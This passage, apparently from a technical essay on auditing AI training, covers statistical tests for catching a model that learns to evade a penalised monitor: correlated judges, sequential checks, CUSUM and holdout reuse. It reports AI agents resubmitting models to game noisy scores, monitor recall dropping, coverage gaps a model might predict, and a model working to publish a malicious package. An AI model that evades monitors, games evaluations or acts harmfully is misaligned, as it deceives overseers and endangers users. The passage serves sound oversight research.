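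*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for language models that judged whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority answer of 100 human annotators taken as correct. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured it for models that chose the better of two responses.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Independent judges they are worth | Limit for any number of judges |
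|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: small open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues: frontier models from three companies | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues: frontier and open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 5.3 |

All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for independent judges of the same quality.

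The three frontier models in the table were right on about 92% of items, far more often than the open-weight models, but they shared more of their errors. Buying the best monitor from each of three companies may therefore give an auditor little more information than buying one. The average correlation between frontier and open-weight judges was only 0.07, which suggests that auditors should mix strong and weak monitors. However, Aether's results suggest that a weak held-out monitor may be vulnerable to spillover when the developer penalises a strong one.

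An auditor who counts every monitor's verdict as a separate observation will raise too many false alarms. Hossain and colleagues compared that approach with a test that counts each item once. On some kinds of question, only the test that counted every verdict found a significant difference in up to 28% of simulated comparisons, while on others this happened in 2% or fewer. They estimate that counting the ten open-weight judges' verdicts separately understates the variance by a factor of 2.85. With an error that large, a one-sided test at the 5% level would raise a false alarm about one time in six.

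These correlations come from tasks where judges were often wrong, and may differ for monitors for rare misbehaviour. An auditor can estimate the correlations for their own monitors from the labelled episodes already needed to measure recall, if those episodes include enough errors.

### Dividing the budget

An auditor need not give every test the same share of the 5%. Drug regulators have long dealt with multiple tests, because most trials measure several outcomes. In a summary of its 2022 guidance, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, the FDA recommends specifying every outcome, time point and analysis in advance, and then choosing the most powerful method that suits the trial.

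The auditor can make one gap the primary comparison, give it the whole 5%, and treat the other 99 as exploratory. This reduces the episodes needed for the primary test from 14,300 to 5,190. A large exploratory gap justifies a new test on fresh episodes, but not a claim of divergence. The reason is that a desire for success can influence which analyses researchers choose after a trial has failed, according to an FDA draft quoted by the professional society RAPS. This design suits a developer who penalises one behaviour and trusts one held-out monitor more than the rest.

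With **a fixed order**, the auditor ranks the behaviours beforehand and tests each at the full 5%, stopping at the first that is not significant. The order can decide the result. With the p-values in the first table, testing from the top down gives four alarms, while testing from the bottom up gives none, because cover-ups come first and their p-value is 0.300. Even if all five gaps are real and each independent test has 80% power, the auditor reaches and detects the fifth only 33% of the time.

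**Unequal shares.** The auditor could give 3% to the most harmful behaviour and 0.5% to each of the other four. With 8,400 episodes at each checkpoint, power for a gap of 0.5 points would be 90% for the most harmful behaviour and 72% for each of the others, compared with 80% for all five under equal shares. The loss of power for the other four is small, and unlike a fixed order, this method always lets the auditor test every behaviour. A variant called the fallback method also ranks the behaviours and, when one raises an alarm, passes its share to the next. An alarm for the most harmful behaviour would then raise the second behaviour's share from 0.5% to 3.5%.

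Unequal shares are the safest default when several behaviours could do serious harm, because the auditor may not know which one training will affect. The developer should not set the shares alone, since it could give a very small share to the behaviour it least wants to find.

### One pooled test

A penalty might produce a gap in every comparison, each too small to detect on its own. A pooled test checks whether the gaps taken together differ from zero. The simplest version averages them. Another divides each gap by its standard error, squares the results and adds them up, so that positive and negative gaps do not cancel out.

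The next table shows the chance of an alarm in two cases, with a total α of 5%. The calculation is for 100 independent gaps, each assumed to be measured as precisely as the running example's gap is with 5,190 episodes per checkpoint.

| Real gaps | Separate tests with Bonferroni | Average of all gaps | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points in all 100 comparisons | 23% | over 99% | 49% |
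| 1.0 point in one comparison, none in the rest | 96% | 13% | 49% |

Averaging detects the diffuse gap very well because the random errors largely cancel. It hides the concentrated gap because the 99 comparisons with no gap dilute it to an average of 0.01 points. A test based on the sum of squares has the same power in both cases because the sum is the same, apart from chance.

Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, work out when each approach is best as the number of tests grows. The sum of squares is close to optimal if the number of real effects is at least about the square root of the number of tests. Looking for the largest single effect is optimal if the number of real effects is no more than about the fourth root of the number of tests. In between, they recommend higher criticism, which checks whether there are more moderately large results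 than chance would produce. For 100 tests, this suggests a pooled test for ten or more real gaps and separate tests for three or fewer, though these are only rough guides with so few tests.

Higher criticism is risky for an auditor whose monitors make similar mistakes. *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals* (2020) cites earlier work showing that even weak correlation can dramatically change the null distribution of higher criticism, while a test based on the largest effect can control its false-alarm rate under any correlation.

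Correlation also removes much of the benefit of averaging. If the 100 gaps had an average correlation of 0.2, averaging them would reduce noise less than averaging five independent gaps, and the power to detect the diffuse gap would drop from over 99% to about 29%. The auditor would also have to set the threshold for the average by shuffling, because a threshold that assumed independence would cause many false alarms.

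An auditor who doesn't know which pattern to expect can allot a 2.5% false-alarm rate to the test of the average and 2.5% to the separate tests. With independent gaps, power is still over 99% for the diffuse gap and about 93% for the concentrated one. But if only the test of the average raises an alarm, the auditor knows that something has diverged but not which behaviour to investigate.

### Searching for behaviours nobody listed

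All these methods assume that the auditor wrote down the tests beforehand. A language model agent can also propose patterns while searching a trained model's behaviour. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, tried several ways of doing this on tasks like finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. The agents relied on their own judgement instead of statistical tests. The researchers tried to replicate each reported pattern with 100 new queries, and they estimate that between 40% and 95% of the patterns were false, depending on the method.

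Madras and colleagues then let the agents use half the queries to propose patterns and tested those patterns on the other half. To correct for the number of tests, they used e-BH, a version of Benjamini–Hochberg that remains valid however the tests are correlated. It replaces p-values with e-values, which average at most 1 when there is no real effect and grow with the evidence for one. This brought the false discovery rate down to about the 10% target but lost 36% of the true discoveries on average. With 100 candidates and a 10% target, basic e-BH requires an e-value of 1,000 for a lone discovery. Under one standard conversion, 1/(2√p), that corresponds to a p-value of 1 in 4 million, whereas 1 in 1,000 is enough under Benjamini–Hochberg. They recovered some power with a method called DISCO, which corrects for the number of patterns actually tested instead of a maximum fixed in advance.

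### The decoy-calibrated audit

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) tested JANUS, another way to screen many candidate patterns. The auditor lists yes/no properties of the test questions, such as whether a question is long, and compares the model's error rate on questions with and without each property. To learn how large a difference can arise by chance, the auditor shuffles the yes/no labels to make decoy properties.

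Suppose there are 41 real properties and 100 decoys. If two decoys have differences above a given threshold, the auditor estimates that 2 × 41/100 = 0.82 real properties would exceed it by chance. If ten real properties exceed it, the estimated share of false findings is 8.2%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. It then checks the selected properties on separate questions, where the difference must have the same sign and be at least 10 percentage points.

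In an audit of Claude Haiku 4.5 on 160 questions about linked tables, JANUS confirmed six patterns. Five involved questions that needed a long chain of lookups. The model made errors on 65% of those questions, compared with 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed no patterns in samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2. Benjamini–Hochberg with a 10% target and the same second check gave identical results in all three audits.

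To measure false reports, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that no pattern was real, and repeated each audit 50,000 times. The table shows how often each method reported at least one pattern, before and after the check on separate questions.

| Audit | Benjamini–Hochberg, before | Benjamini–Hochberg, after | Decoys, before | Decoys, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 5.4% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
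| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 8.5% |

The second check removed at least 60% of the false reports in every case. Decoys did worst on LongBench v2, which had 41 properties and only 100 decoys. If no decoy exceeds the largest real difference, the estimated share of false findings is zero, even if chance could easily have produced that difference. With independent properties and no ties, the largest difference among 41 meaningless properties would exceed all 100 decoys 29% of the time. Using 1,000 decoys lowered the rate of false reports after the check from 8.4% to 3.7%, which was still higher than the rate for Benjamini–Hochberg. An auditor who can calculate ordinary permutation p-values therefore has little reason to use decoys.

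JANUS had low power in audits of these sizes. The researchers simulated audits with one real pattern and counted how often JANUS confirmed it. When the true difference in error rates was 5 to 15 percentage points, JANUS confirmed the pattern in less than 10% of simulations. To be confirmed in 80% of simulations, the difference had to be about 36 or 37 points in the first two audits and 46 or 47 in the LongBench v2 audit. The lack of findings on the public benchmarks therefore doesn't rule out large real differences. Collecting more questions would help only with patterns above the 10-point minimum, because the second check would reject smaller ones more reliably as the sample grew.

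Splitting the data reduces power when the tests are fixed in advance. Suppose an auditor with 14,300 episodes per checkpoint screens 100 gaps at 5% on half of them, then tests the survivors on the other half with Bonferroni. About six gaps should survive the screen if one is real and the tests are independent. Power for a real gap of 0.5 points would be about 63%, compared with 80% if the auditor had applied Bonferroni to all the episodes at once. Splitting is worthwhile when someone looks at the first half to decide what to test, because only the second half then remains unexamined.

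## Checking repeatedly during training

A training run can last for weeks, so an auditor who tests for a gap only at the end may discover a divergence that began in the first few days. Regular checks catch a divergence sooner, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm. If developers see the results and adjust training in response, they may also end up fitting the model to the held-out score, which would then no longer be an independent check.

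### How repeated looks cause false alarms

Medical researchers met this problem in clinical trials, which doctors want to stop early if one treatment is clearly better. In 1974 the statistician Klim McPherson published a note on what happens when researchers test accumulating data ten times at the 5% level. The false-alarm rate rises to nearly 20%, as Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recount in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data*. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe had published calculations in 1969 showing a rate of about 19% for two-sided tests. For one-sided tests it is about 17%.

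Ten independent tests would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time. The rate is lower here because each test reuses the data from the earlier ones. An auditor of a training run may not be able to reuse data this way, because each checkpoint is a different model and needs fresh episodes. If every check compares its checkpoint with the same starting batch, and all the batches are the same size, any two estimated gaps have a correlation of about 0.5, and ten checks give at least one false alarm about 25% of the time.

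With 100 looks at accumulating data, the false alarm rate is about 37%, and someone who keeps looking forever is certain to get a significant result eventually. The statistician Francis Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

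### Planning the looks in advance

McPherson's remedy was to use a stricter threshold. Testing at 1.07% on each of ten looks keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. A Bonferroni correction would set the threshold at 0.5%, which is stricter than necessary because the tests share data.

A constant threshold uses up much of the false-alarm budget on early looks, when there are too few episodes to find anything but a very large gap. In 1979 O'Brien and Fleming proposed thresholds that start very high and end close to the usual one. Lan and DeMets made this more flexible in 1983 with the alpha-spending function, which states how much of the budget the auditor may have used by the time a fraction t of the planned episodes is in. For a one-sided budget of 5%, a common choice is

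Budget spent by t = 2 × [1 − Φ(1.96/√t)]

At each look, the auditor calculates the total false-alarm probability allowed so far and subtracts the amount used at earlier looks. The auditor then sets the threshold so that the chance of a first false alarm at this look equals the difference.

| Episodes collected | Budget spent so far | Threshold (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.01% | 3.75 |
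| 50% | 0.56% | 2.54 |
| 75% | 2.36% | 2.02 |
| 100% | 5.00% | 1.72 |

The last threshold is only slightly above the 1.645 of a single test, so the four looks require a few per cent more episodes. A constant threshold of about 2.07 would require about a fifth more, but would be more likely to raise an early alarm. The function depends only on the fraction of episodes collected, so the auditor can add or move a look later, as long as the latest gap isn't the reason for the change.

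This method suits an auditor who collects episodes from two fixed checkpoints in several batches and wants to stop early if the gap is obvious. It requires planning the total number of episodes in advance.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, needs no planned total. The auditor updates the likelihood ratio for a gap of a chosen size after every episode. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the approximate rule is:

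- Raise an alarm when the ratio reaches 0.80/0.05 = 16.
- Clear the run when it falls to 0.20/0.95 = 0.21.
- Otherwise, sample another episode.

In the running example, the share of episodes that only B flags rises from 0.5% to 0.8%. Each B-only flag multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and every other episode multiplies it by 99.2/99.5, or about 0.997. The sequential test needs about 2,500 episodes on average if the rate has risen and 2,050 if it has not. A test of fixed size needs about 4,060, though an individual sequential audit can run longer than that.

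Wald's test ends with a decision, but an auditor may prefer a measure of evidence that stays valid whenever they stop, even if they run out of money and resume a month later. An e-process is such a measure. It is a running version of the e-values that Madras and colleagues used, and Ramdas and colleagues explain it as a betting game. The auditor starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each outcome before seeing it, at odds that would break even on average if there were no gap. If there is no gap, the chance that the auditor ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however often they look.

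Discordant episodes make a convenient game if the starting gap was zero. As in McNemar's test, the odds between B alone and A alone are then even unless a gap has appeared. In the running example, B alone accounts for 8 of every 11 after training. The best bet against a specific alternative multiplies the wealth W by the likelihood ratio:

- B alone flags the episode: W becomes W × (8/11)/(1/2) = 1.45 W
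- A alone flags it: W becomes W × (3/11)/(1/2) = 0.55 W
- The monitors agree: W does not change

Here are five invented batches of 1,000 episodes.

| Batch | B only | A only | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 1.22 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 8.67 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 3.25 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 2.24 | 24.2 |

The wealth passes 20 in the fifth batch, which is enough for an alarm at the 5% level. With the running example's gap, reaching 20 takes roughly 2,500 episodes on average. A test that can be stopped at any time gives weaker evidence from the same data, though. A single test planned for these 53 discordant episodes would have given a p-value of about 0.7%, whereas a wealth of 24.2 guarantees only a p-value of at most 1/24.2, or about 4%.

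An auditor who bets on the wrong share keeps the guarantee but makes money more slowly, or loses it. They can hedge by dividing the starting money among several bets, which Ramdas and colleagues call the method of mixtures.

The same game can produce a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value. For 90% confidence, the auditor plays a separate game against each possible gap size and keeps the sizes against which the wealth has never reached 10. The resulting intervals are wider than ordinary ones. In one standard construction for normally distributed data, they extend at least 2.76 standard errors each way, compared with 1.645 for a single 90% interval. With 10,000 episodes at each checkpoint and an estimated gap of 0.5 points, the interval would run from about 0.10 to 0.90 points instead of 0.26 to 0.74. The auditor can use either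 interval to reach the three verdicts described earlier, but needs the wider one to apply them after every batch.

### Detecting a change at an unknown moment

These methods work best if the gap is present from the start or never appears. But a model may train normally for a long time before it finds a way around monitor A, and the episodes before then delay the alarm. If an auditor bets on a B-only rate of 0.8% during 100,000 episodes in which the rate stays at 0.5%, it takes about 86,000 more episodes to recover the starting wealth after the rate rises to 0.8%.

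The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for industrial inspection, solves this by cancelling the debt. It adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios but never lets the total S fall below zero:

New S = max(0, old S + ln[P(episode if the rate is 0.8%) / P(episode if the rate is 0.5%)])

A B-only flag adds 0.470 and any other episode subtracts 0.00302. An auditor who updates once per batch of 5,000 episodes therefore subtracts 15.1 per batch and adds 0.473 for each B-only flag in it. In the next table, the rate rises from 0.5% to 0.8% after the fourth batch, so the expected number of flags per batch rises from 25 to 40.

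| Batch | B-only flags | Change | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | −2.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 22 | −4.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 33 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 24 | −3.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 41 | +4.3 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 37 | +2.4 | 6.7 |
| 7 | 44 | +5.7 | 12.4 |
| 8 | 39 | +3.3 | 15.8 |

With a threshold of 13.8, the alarm comes after the eighth batch, 20,000 episodes after the change. The high count in the third batch has no lasting effect because the fourth batch offsets it.

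A CUSUM that runs indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm, so its false-alarm budget is an average interval between false alarms instead of a probability. A threshold of h guarantees an average of at least eʰ updates between false alarms. If the CUSUM updates after every episode, a threshold of about 13.8 guarantees an average of at least a million episodes between them, because ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8.

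### False alarms against delay

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to reach. After the change, S rises on average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new rate and the old one, which measures how much evidence an average episode supplies. This gives

Delay ≈ ln(mean episodes between false alarms) / KL divergence

For a rise from 0.5% to 0.8%, the divergence is

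0.008 × ln(0.008/0.005) + 0.992 × ln(0.992/0.995) ≈ 0.000765

At one false alarm per million episodes, the delay is 13.8/0.000765, or about 18,000 sampled episodes. At one per ten million, it is about 21,000, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 3,000 episodes. The size of the rise affects the delay much more. If the B-only rate rose to only 0.6%, the delay at one false alarm per million would be about 146,000 episodes.

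The formula is a first-order approximation that becomes accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare, and in this example it overestimates the number of episodes needed for detection. A refined approximation gives about 7,000 episodes at one false alarm per million episodes and 10,000 at one per ten million. The guarantee behind the threshold is loose when each episode carries so little evidence, and a threshold of 13.8 would produce less than one false alarm per billion episodes. Updating in batches shows part of this slack, because a million episodes is only 200 batches of 5,000. A threshold of ln(200) = 5.3 is therefore enough, and with it the alarm in the table would have come after the sixth batch.

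An auditor may still want some of the slack, because the calculation assumes that the starting rate is exactly 0.5%. If it was 0.6%, a threshold of 13.8 would give a false alarm a little more often than once per million episodes. A threshold of about 6.4, which gives one per million at a starting rate of 0.5%, would give one about every 60,000. Tasks that change during training can also cause extra false alarms, as can repeated attempts at one task, whose flags arrive in clusters. The best way to set the threshold is to simulate the CUSUM on episodes from control runs.

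The auditor also has to convert the average interval between false alarms into the probability of at least one during the whole run. If the audit samples 200,000 episodes and false alarms occur once per million on average, that probability is about 18%. Keeping it to 5% requires an average interval of about 4 million episodes. An auditor running several monitors must divide the 5% among them, but by the same formula even 100 monitors would add only about 6,000 episodes to the delay.

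### When developers act on the held-out score

Sequential tests control the false alarms caused by checking repeatedly. They do not help if the developer uses the results to choose between models, because that choice selects for low scores on B.

Chance causes part of this problem. Suppose a developer compares 20 checkpoints, all with a true B flag rate of 1.0%, using 5,000 episodes from each. On average, the lowest measured rate will be about 0.74%. If the developer picks that checkpoint and reports the same measurement, the running example's gap shrinks from 0.5 points to about 0.24. In a fresh batch of episodes from that checkpoint, the measured rate would average 1.0%.

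The other part is real, and a fresh batch would not reveal it. Some checkpoints may have low scores because the model behaves better, and others because it has learned to write in a way that B misses. Choosing the lowest score favours both kinds. The best-of-n experiments by Gao and colleagues apply the same selection to answers instead of whole models.

Machine learning researchers have studied the chance part closely because they often reuse test data. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 variables, none related to the label. The analyst kept variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the best 500. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set, although no classifier's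 true accuracy could exceed 50%.

### Thresholdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the held-out data. For each question about an average, such as a model's accuracy, it works as follows:

1. Compare the average on the training data with the average on the held-out data.
2. If they differ by less than a threshold with some random noise added, return the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
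3. If they differ by more, return the held-out average with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

The method guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is close to the true average in the population the data came from, even if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set if few of them count against the budget. The comparison in the first step also works with any other guess in place of the training average, so a developer could predict B's flag rate for a new checkpoint, and the auditor's software would either confirm the prediction or correct it.

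The proof requires sample sizes far too large for an oversight audit. Under the theorem, answering 100 questions to within 0.3 percentage points, with a budget of five corrections and a 5% chance of failure, would take more than 7 billion episodes. In their simulations, Dwork and colleagues used much less noise than the proof requires, and Thresholdout still prevented the false 63%. This is encouraging, but the simulations covered only one kind of analyst and don't guarantee the same result for others.

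*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents an algorithm for public leaderboards in machine learning competitions. The algorithm compares each submitted model's error rate on the held-out data with the best rate shown so far. If the new rate is lower by more than a fixed step, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise the leaderboard doesn't change. If an audit applied the same rule to a held-out flag rate that started at 2.0%, with a step of 0.2 percentage points, a developer could see at most ten new values, however many checkpoints they submitted.

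The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score. After k submissions tested on n examples, the displayed score is within roughly (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the lowest true error rate, up to a constant factor. On an ordinary leaderboard, this gap can grow with the square root of k. Blum and Hardt show this with an attack that needs no knowledge of the task. The attacker submits random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. With 4,000 yes/no questions and 500 submissions, the vote would appear to be about 58% accurate, although it would do no better than chance on new questions. In their experiments, this attack badly biased the ordinary leaderboard but only slightly biased the Ladder. The two ranked 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating contest in almost the same order.

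The protection weakens if one person can use many accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples the Ladder needs then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer with ten teams, or ten AI agents, should therefore send all their submissions through one account.

Thresholdout and the Ladder both keep the reported score close to the score that B would give on unlimited data, but they cannot ensure that B still measures misbehaviour. If fresh episodes are easy to generate, the auditor can avoid most of the error due to chance without either algorithm. Even with accurate scores, a developer can still select models whose misbehaviour B misses.

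### Selection by automated researchers

An August 2026 study from Anthropic's Fellows Program provides some evidence on how badly selection spoils a held-out measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers). Five agents, all Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received its scores on three to five benchmarks, and tried again. The agents never saw the test examples, so they could improve their scores only by proposing methods and keeping what worked. They were told that the results would be tested again on a separate held-out benchmark, but not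 which one, and the operating system blocked access to its data.

For all ten problems, the method with the best scores also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. This is good evidence that selection on several benchmarks can produce improvements that carry over. But beating the untrained model is a weak test, because a method could pass it while improving far more on the optimised benchmarks than on the held-out one. Oversight audits are meant to detect this kind of gap.

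The results were much worse when the agents optimised a single benchmark. In an experiment on prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the winning method closed 70.9% of the distance to a perfect score on the benchmark it had optimised, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method had learned something specific to one benchmark. However, their chart shows that it also closed 69.4% on a third benchmark that the agents had not optimised. An auditor would have found a gap of only 1.5 percentage points by holding out that benchmark, but about 83 or 69 points by holding out one of the other two.

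The result was clearer in a larger experiment on jailbreaks, in which each of three eight-agent teams optimised a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap to a perfect score. Each team's winning method was also scored on three benchmarks the team had not optimised, and the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a 0-to-1 scale. Two of the benchmarks also rewarded models for refusing too much. On one of these, methods that failed a separate check for refusing harmless requests closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for methods that passed.

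Chen and colleagues also tested whether a higher rank meant better behaviour in Petri, an automated audit that improvises conversations and rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a method near the middle of the ranking scored 2.5, and the top-ranked method scored 2.1. For deception, the scores were 7.5, 5.4 and 5.7, in the same order. Most of the improvement therefore came from reaching the middle of the ranking. The researchers audited only four methods for each of the two problems, and say that the gains may have continued too slowly for them to detect. If the gains did stop, the optimised score kept improving after behaviour no longer did, even though no reward included a benchmark.

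The agents also exploited noise. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. One such resubmission reached the top three for its problem. The Ladder is designed to prevent this by leaving the displayed score unchanged after a small lucky improvement.

### A practical scheme

The safest answer to give a developer is "alarm" or "no alarm". If the auditor plans 20 checks and stops at the first alarm, the whole series has only 21 possible outcomes, the same number as a single flag rate between 0% and 2% rounded to a tenth of a point.

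This restriction also simplifies the statistics. Until the first alarm, every answer is "no alarm", so the developer learns nothing that could help them fit the next model to the auditor's sample. An ordinary Bonferroni correction is therefore enough, even if the auditor reuses the same tasks throughout. For 20 checks, that means an α of 0.25% each, or about 11,200 episodes per checkpoint for a gap of 0.5 points. Dwork and colleagues analyse a more general version, SparseValidate, which allows a limited number of alarms. If it allows three, their bound multiplies the chance of a false alarm at the twentieth check by up to 1,351. Compensating for that would raise the requirement to about 25,000 episodes.

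Developers need more than an alarm to fix a problem, so they should have their own monitors to consult freely, though those monitors no longer count as held out. The auditor runs B on a fixed schedule and keeps its scores, instructions and flagged episodes private. At least one more monitor, preferably of a different type, stays in reserve, and nobody runs it on the model until the auditor needs it.

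After an alarm, the auditor can release the episodes that B flagged so that the developer can investigate. B then becomes one of the developer's monitors, and a reserve monitor evaluates the repaired model. If B evaluated it, the developer could keep retraining until B stopped raising alarms. An audit with 80% power misses one decoupled run in five, so if a developer makes five independent attempts and all are decoupled, there is a 67% chance that B misses at least one. The plan should limit the number of attempts and count any that the developer abandons. Each alarm uses up a reserve monitor, so the plan should also limit the number of training runs to what the supply can cover.

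## How small a decoupling can be caught before harm

While an auditor collects enough episodes to detect a gap, the model keeps working, and some of its misbehaviour gets past monitor A. If the auditor checks only a random share of episodes, the number missed is roughly

Episodes A misses before a likely alarm ≈ (episodes needed / share of episodes audited) × rate of missed episodes

In the running example, B alone flags 0.8% of episodes after training. Suppose B is always right, so each of these is an incident A missed. Suppose also that the developer runs B on 1% of episodes. With a known starting gap, the auditor needs 2,720 episodes scored by B. The model completes 272,000 episodes in that time, including about 2,200 incidents that A missed. The table applies the same calculation, using unrounded figures, to the designs from earlier sections.

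| Design | Episodes audited | Episodes run | Incidents A misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting gap known | 2,720 | 272,000 | 2,200 |
| Starting gap estimated | 5,190 | 519,000 | 4,150 |
| Starting gap estimated, 100 tests | 14,300 | 1.4 million | 11,500 |

Only the episodes collected after training lead to incidents. An auditor who measures the starting gap with 50,000 episodes from the original model needs about 2,860 episodes after training, which lowers the number of incidents in the second row from 4,150 to about 2,300.

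Before training, A already missed 0.5% of episodes, so the penalty caused about 820 of the 2,200 incidents in the first row. A likely alarm here means an 80% chance of one. For a 95% chance, the first row rises to about 3,800 incidents. If the gap opens at an unknown moment and the auditor uses the CUSUM described earlier, the figure is about 5,600.

The developer's response time can matter more than any of this. If the model handles a million tasks a day, the first design reaches its 272,000 episodes in about six and a half hours. If the developer then investigated for two days while the model kept running, there would be 16,000 more incidents. A developer in that position should restrict the model as soon as the alarm sounds and investigate afterwards, even though some alarms will be false.

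B's mistakes also affect the count. If B catches only half of the incidents that A misses, the true number is twice the number it catches. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that one of the company's monitors had 87% recall on a set of 20 difficult transcripts. Recall fell to 63% when testers put 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless material before each transcript, and to 32% when they also put another 200,000 after it. Anthropic considers the last test less realistic because the company runs the monitor many times during a long transcript. If B's recall were 63%, 2,200 flagged incidents would imply about 3,500 real ones.

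### Audit shares in practice

The share of traffic a developer audits usually depends on the kind of traffic. Anthropic runs one automated monitor on the reasoning and output of Mythos Preview, and another that also covers the prompts. For most staff, the first monitor covers all extended reasoning in the most common agent software, and 5% of extended reasoning in other traffic with signs of tool use. The second covers 25% of actions in the common agent software, 0.2% of other traffic with signs of tool use, and a further 0.02% of all traffic.

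The next table applies each share to the running example, assuming the gap opens in traffic audited at that rate and the starting gap is estimated.

| Share audited | Episodes run before a likely alarm | Incidents A misses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,190 | 42 |
| 25% | 21,000 | 170 |
| 5% | 104,000 | 830 |
| 0.2% | 2.6 million | 21,000 |
| 0.02% | 26 million | 208,000 |

Later review stages reduce the effective share further. Anthropic filters the monitors' flags automatically, and researchers read around 50 trajectories a week. In one check, staff mixed five transcripts of simulated attacks into a day's traffic, and the second monitor's filter forwarded four. With so few transcripts, the 95% interval for the filter's recall runs from about 28% to 99%.

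The formula also assumes that the model cannot tell which episodes the auditor will check. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in coverage, but thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to exploit them. It therefore treats the missing coverage as a fixed loss of recall. This is reasonable if misbehaviour is about as common in unaudited as in audited traffic. Random sampling within every kind of traffic would make that assumption easier to defend.

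An audit share can also be zero without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off blocking of dangerous biological requests and recording of flags for about 50,000 outside workers. No sample size helps when the audit share is zero, because the formula divides by zero. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could run a model over every human message afterwards. The error concerned misuse by people, but the same fault in an oversight audit would hide a decoupling just as completely.

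### Auditing everything, or auditing before release

If B reads every episode, the three designs in the first table are likely to raise an alarm after about 22, 42 and 115 incidents. The auditor needs as many verdicts from B as with a 1% sample, but gets them 100 times faster. The extra expense comes when there is no decoupling to find, because the developer still pays for 100 times as many verdicts a day.

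If B checks each action before it takes effect, total auditing also lets the developer block flagged actions, so only misbehaviour that both monitors miss does harm. This requires B to have few false positives, because flagging 1% of a million daily tasks would cause 10,000 interruptions a day.

If an audit takes place before deployment in a sealed test environment, the 22 incidents in the sample harm nobody. However, some gaps are too small for the test to detect. With 14,300 episodes at each checkpoint and a single test, the minimum detectable gap is about 0.3 points, or 3,000 episodes a day for a model that handles a million tasks a day. To detect a gap of ten episodes a day, or 0.001 points, the auditor would need about 1.3 billion episodes at each checkpoint if the monitors kept disagreeing as often as they do in the running example. An audit before release can therefore rule out large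 gaps with far fewer episodes, but the developer has to keep looking for small ones afterwards.

### When one incident is too many

Some actions do serious harm the first time. Anthropic describes an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 worked hard to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence in its environment that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the transcript to make this clearer, the model still took offensive actions.

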